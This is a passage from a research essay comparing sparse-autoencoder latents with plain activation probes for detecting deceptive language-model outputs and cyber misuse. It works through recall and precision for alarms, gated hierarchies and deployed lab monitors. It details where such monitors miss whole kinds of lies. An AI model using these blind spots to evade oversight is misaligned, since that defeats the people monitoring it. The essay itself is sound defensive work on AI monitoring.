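| Any of 21 latents, with independent false alarms | 950 | about 20,800 | 4% |
| Any of 21 latents, all wrong about the same messages | 950 | 999 | 49% |

If the latents' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them fires on an honest message is 1 − 0.999²¹, or about 2.1%. The overseer then catches 400 more deceptive messages but gets almost 20,000 more false alarms. The last row is the best case, where the narrow latents add no false alarms. Real families presumably fall between these two cases, and an overseer can find out where by running all 21 latents on ordinary traffic, most of which is honest.

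If errors are independent, each narrow latent could fire on only about one honest message in 27,500 to keep precision at 36%. That rate would be hard to reach because the latents' weak activations are often unrelated to their labels. Raising each latent's threshold would reduce false alarms but also lose some of the recall the family was meant to provide.

A second check can make low precision tolerable. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier checks every flagged message, confirming 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the rest. After the family alarm, it checks about 21,700 messages, or 2.2% of the traffic, and confirms 855 deceptive messages and about 208 honest ones, for a precision of 80%. After the single latent, it checks only 1,549 messages and reaches a precision of 98%, but confirms only 495 deceptive ones. The second check can remove false alarms with extra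 computation, but it cannot recover messages that the first alarm missed. The first alarm should therefore favour recall, and low recall is the main weakness of an absorbed latent.

### When every child depends on one parent

A hierarchical dictionary groups narrower child latents under a broad parent latent. If a hard gate lets a child fire only when its parent has fired, the children also miss every input the parent misses, so the hierarchy doesn't give the overseer a reliable broad latent.

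Suppose the 20 narrow latents in the example are gated children of the "deception" latent, whose recall is still 55%. The children can fire only when the parent does, so an alarm on any of the 21 latents goes off on the same messages as an alarm on the parent alone. It catches 550 deceptive messages instead of 950. In a deeper tree the misses accumulate. If the latents at each of four levels fire on 95% of the cases that reach them, the deepest one fires on only 81% of all cases.

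A gated miss is also harder to recover than an absorbed one. When an ungated "lying" latent has absorbed deception, it still fires, so the sum along the parent's direction still includes its contribution. When a closed gate switches the child off, the reconstruction loses that contribution too. An overseer could look at the child's score before the gate, but the child was trained only on inputs where its parent fired, so its score on other inputs may mean little. The safest backup is a probe on the original activation vector, which doesn't depend on the gate.

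This risk need not be large. Training discourages a gated parent from switching off where its children are needed. If a hierarchical dictionary raised the parent's recall from 55% to 95%, the gated alarm would catch as much as the ungated family in the example, with 999 false alarms instead of 20,800. But the gated alarm misses whatever the parent misses, so the parent's recall is the first thing to measure.

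A hierarchy lets people review latents from coarse to fine. Suppose a dictionary has 20 broad latents with 20 children each. Someone looking for one narrow concept can read the 20 broad labels, choose a family, and then read the labels of its 20 children, for a total of 40 labels instead of the 400 for all the narrow latents.

The same order helps with flagged messages. Suppose at least one of the 20 children also fires on 90% of the 550 deceptive messages that the parent catches. If each child fires on 0.1% of the parent's false alarms, together they fire on about 20 of them. The overseer can start with these 515 messages, of which 96% are deceptive, and leave the other 1,034, which contain 55 deceptive ones, for later. The real gain would probably be smaller, because children that learn from everything the parent fires on may also learn to fire on its mistakes.

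The risk of missing a parent and the benefit of coarse-to-fine review both follow from how gating works, but nobody seems to have measured either in a working monitor.

### Do dictionaries match plain probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activation vectors.

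To test whether latent probes improve the final choice of classifier, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each task, with and without latent probes among the options. Latent probes scored best in validation on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, a latent probe did no better than plain logistic regression. Latent probes beat the alternatives on about 2% of the datasets.

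Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text initially made dictionaries look better, raising that share to about 20%, but the share fell to 9% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Across eight newer designs, including Matryoshka dictionaries, average probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Harmful intent is a closer parallel to deception, because it is broad and has many kinds. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a plain linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of that gap. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which plain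 probes detected deceptive behaviour better than probes on latents. Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, although it called Matryoshka dictionaries an optimistic sign.

These results don't show that absorption caused the latents to fail. Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The model may not treat harmful intent as one concept, the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or latents for misleading cues may be as easy to use as latents for the real signal.

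Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied by disputing that such tests measure a dictionary's quality. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better than plain ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, answered that such a large gap implies that the dictionary failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the dictionary is poor. This disagreement matters less to an overseer than to researchers, because a plain probe is the better detector on either view.

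More recent work on deception is harder to read. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using either the activation vectors of Gemma 2 27B or a dictionary with 131,072 latents. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The results for logistic regression were:

| Lie | ROC-AUC, activation vectors | ROC-AUC, latents | Recall, activation vectors | Recall, latents |
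|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about what the model is | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying that it knows something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

The ROC-AUCs are close, but three of the four pairs are at chance or below, so their similarity is little evidence in favour of the dictionary. Recall is lower with latents for all four kinds of lie, but that comparison uses a fixed cut-off. A different cut-off could raise recall but also cause more false alarms.

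The dictionary doesn't seem to be the main problem here. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive, and trained and tested a new probe on the same kind of lie. ROC-AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.92 with activation vectors and almost the same with latents, so the latents had kept most of the information. The earlier probes failed because they did not generalize from one set of lies to another, as in the experiments of Yoo and Skapars. A plain probe can therefore also miss whole kinds of deception, even without absorption.

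The strongest remaining argument for dictionaries is that they are useful for discovery. A latent for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training the plain probe that performed so well. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent for ungrammatical sentences to find wrong labels in a standard dataset, although they could also find them with an ordinary classifier. Similarly, Marks reports that searching by meaning was a good alternative to a dictionary in an auditing game.

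Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no available data can isolate what the overseer cares about. One of his examples is distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks the human believes. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put enough effort into collecting data. If Marks is right, an overseer might have to rely on latents because there are no labels to train a probe. But without labels, the overseer also can't measure the latents' recall, so an undetected gap would do the most harm in these cases.

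### What laboratories use for monitoring

Two monitors that AI companies described in 2026 read activation vectors directly and use no dictionary latents. Both look for cyber misuse, not deception.

Google has deployed probes for this purpose in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues describe probes that read the activation vectors from a middle layer while the model processes a user's request. In the arrangement that worked best, the probe works together with a language model:

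- If the probe's score is below a lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is above an upper threshold, the system flags the request.
- If the score is between the two, a language model reads the request and decides.

Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and leaving the rest to the probe gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read everything also did better than Flash alone. As in the worked example, the language model can't correct a miss if the probe's score is below the lower threshold.

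These probes also had gaps. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues changed the probe to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average. They found that broad coverage required both a better design and varied training data.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. The monitor is a small network that scores every token of a conversation, including the model's own reasoning and actions. Reflection AI trained it on more than a million labelled passages. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model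 that read the text.

Precision would still be a problem if misuse were rare. With 93.1% recall and false alarms on 5% of harmless messages, the monitor would catch 931 of the 1,000 bad messages in the worked example and raise about 50,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on everyday traffic should be lower, since Alfano and colleagues set the threshold on difficult harmless cases. They note that developers often pair probes with a language model because probes alone tend to be less accurate, although theirs did better than the text monitor in this test.

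To cover the many kinds of cyber misuse, Alfano and colleagues generated conversations for attack techniques listed in public catalogues. A language model then labelled each passage by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and passages with uncertain answers stayed unlabelled. For deception, the closest equivalent to these catalogues is a list like the 16 kinds for which Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions, and answering policy questions can't establish whether the model believed what it said.
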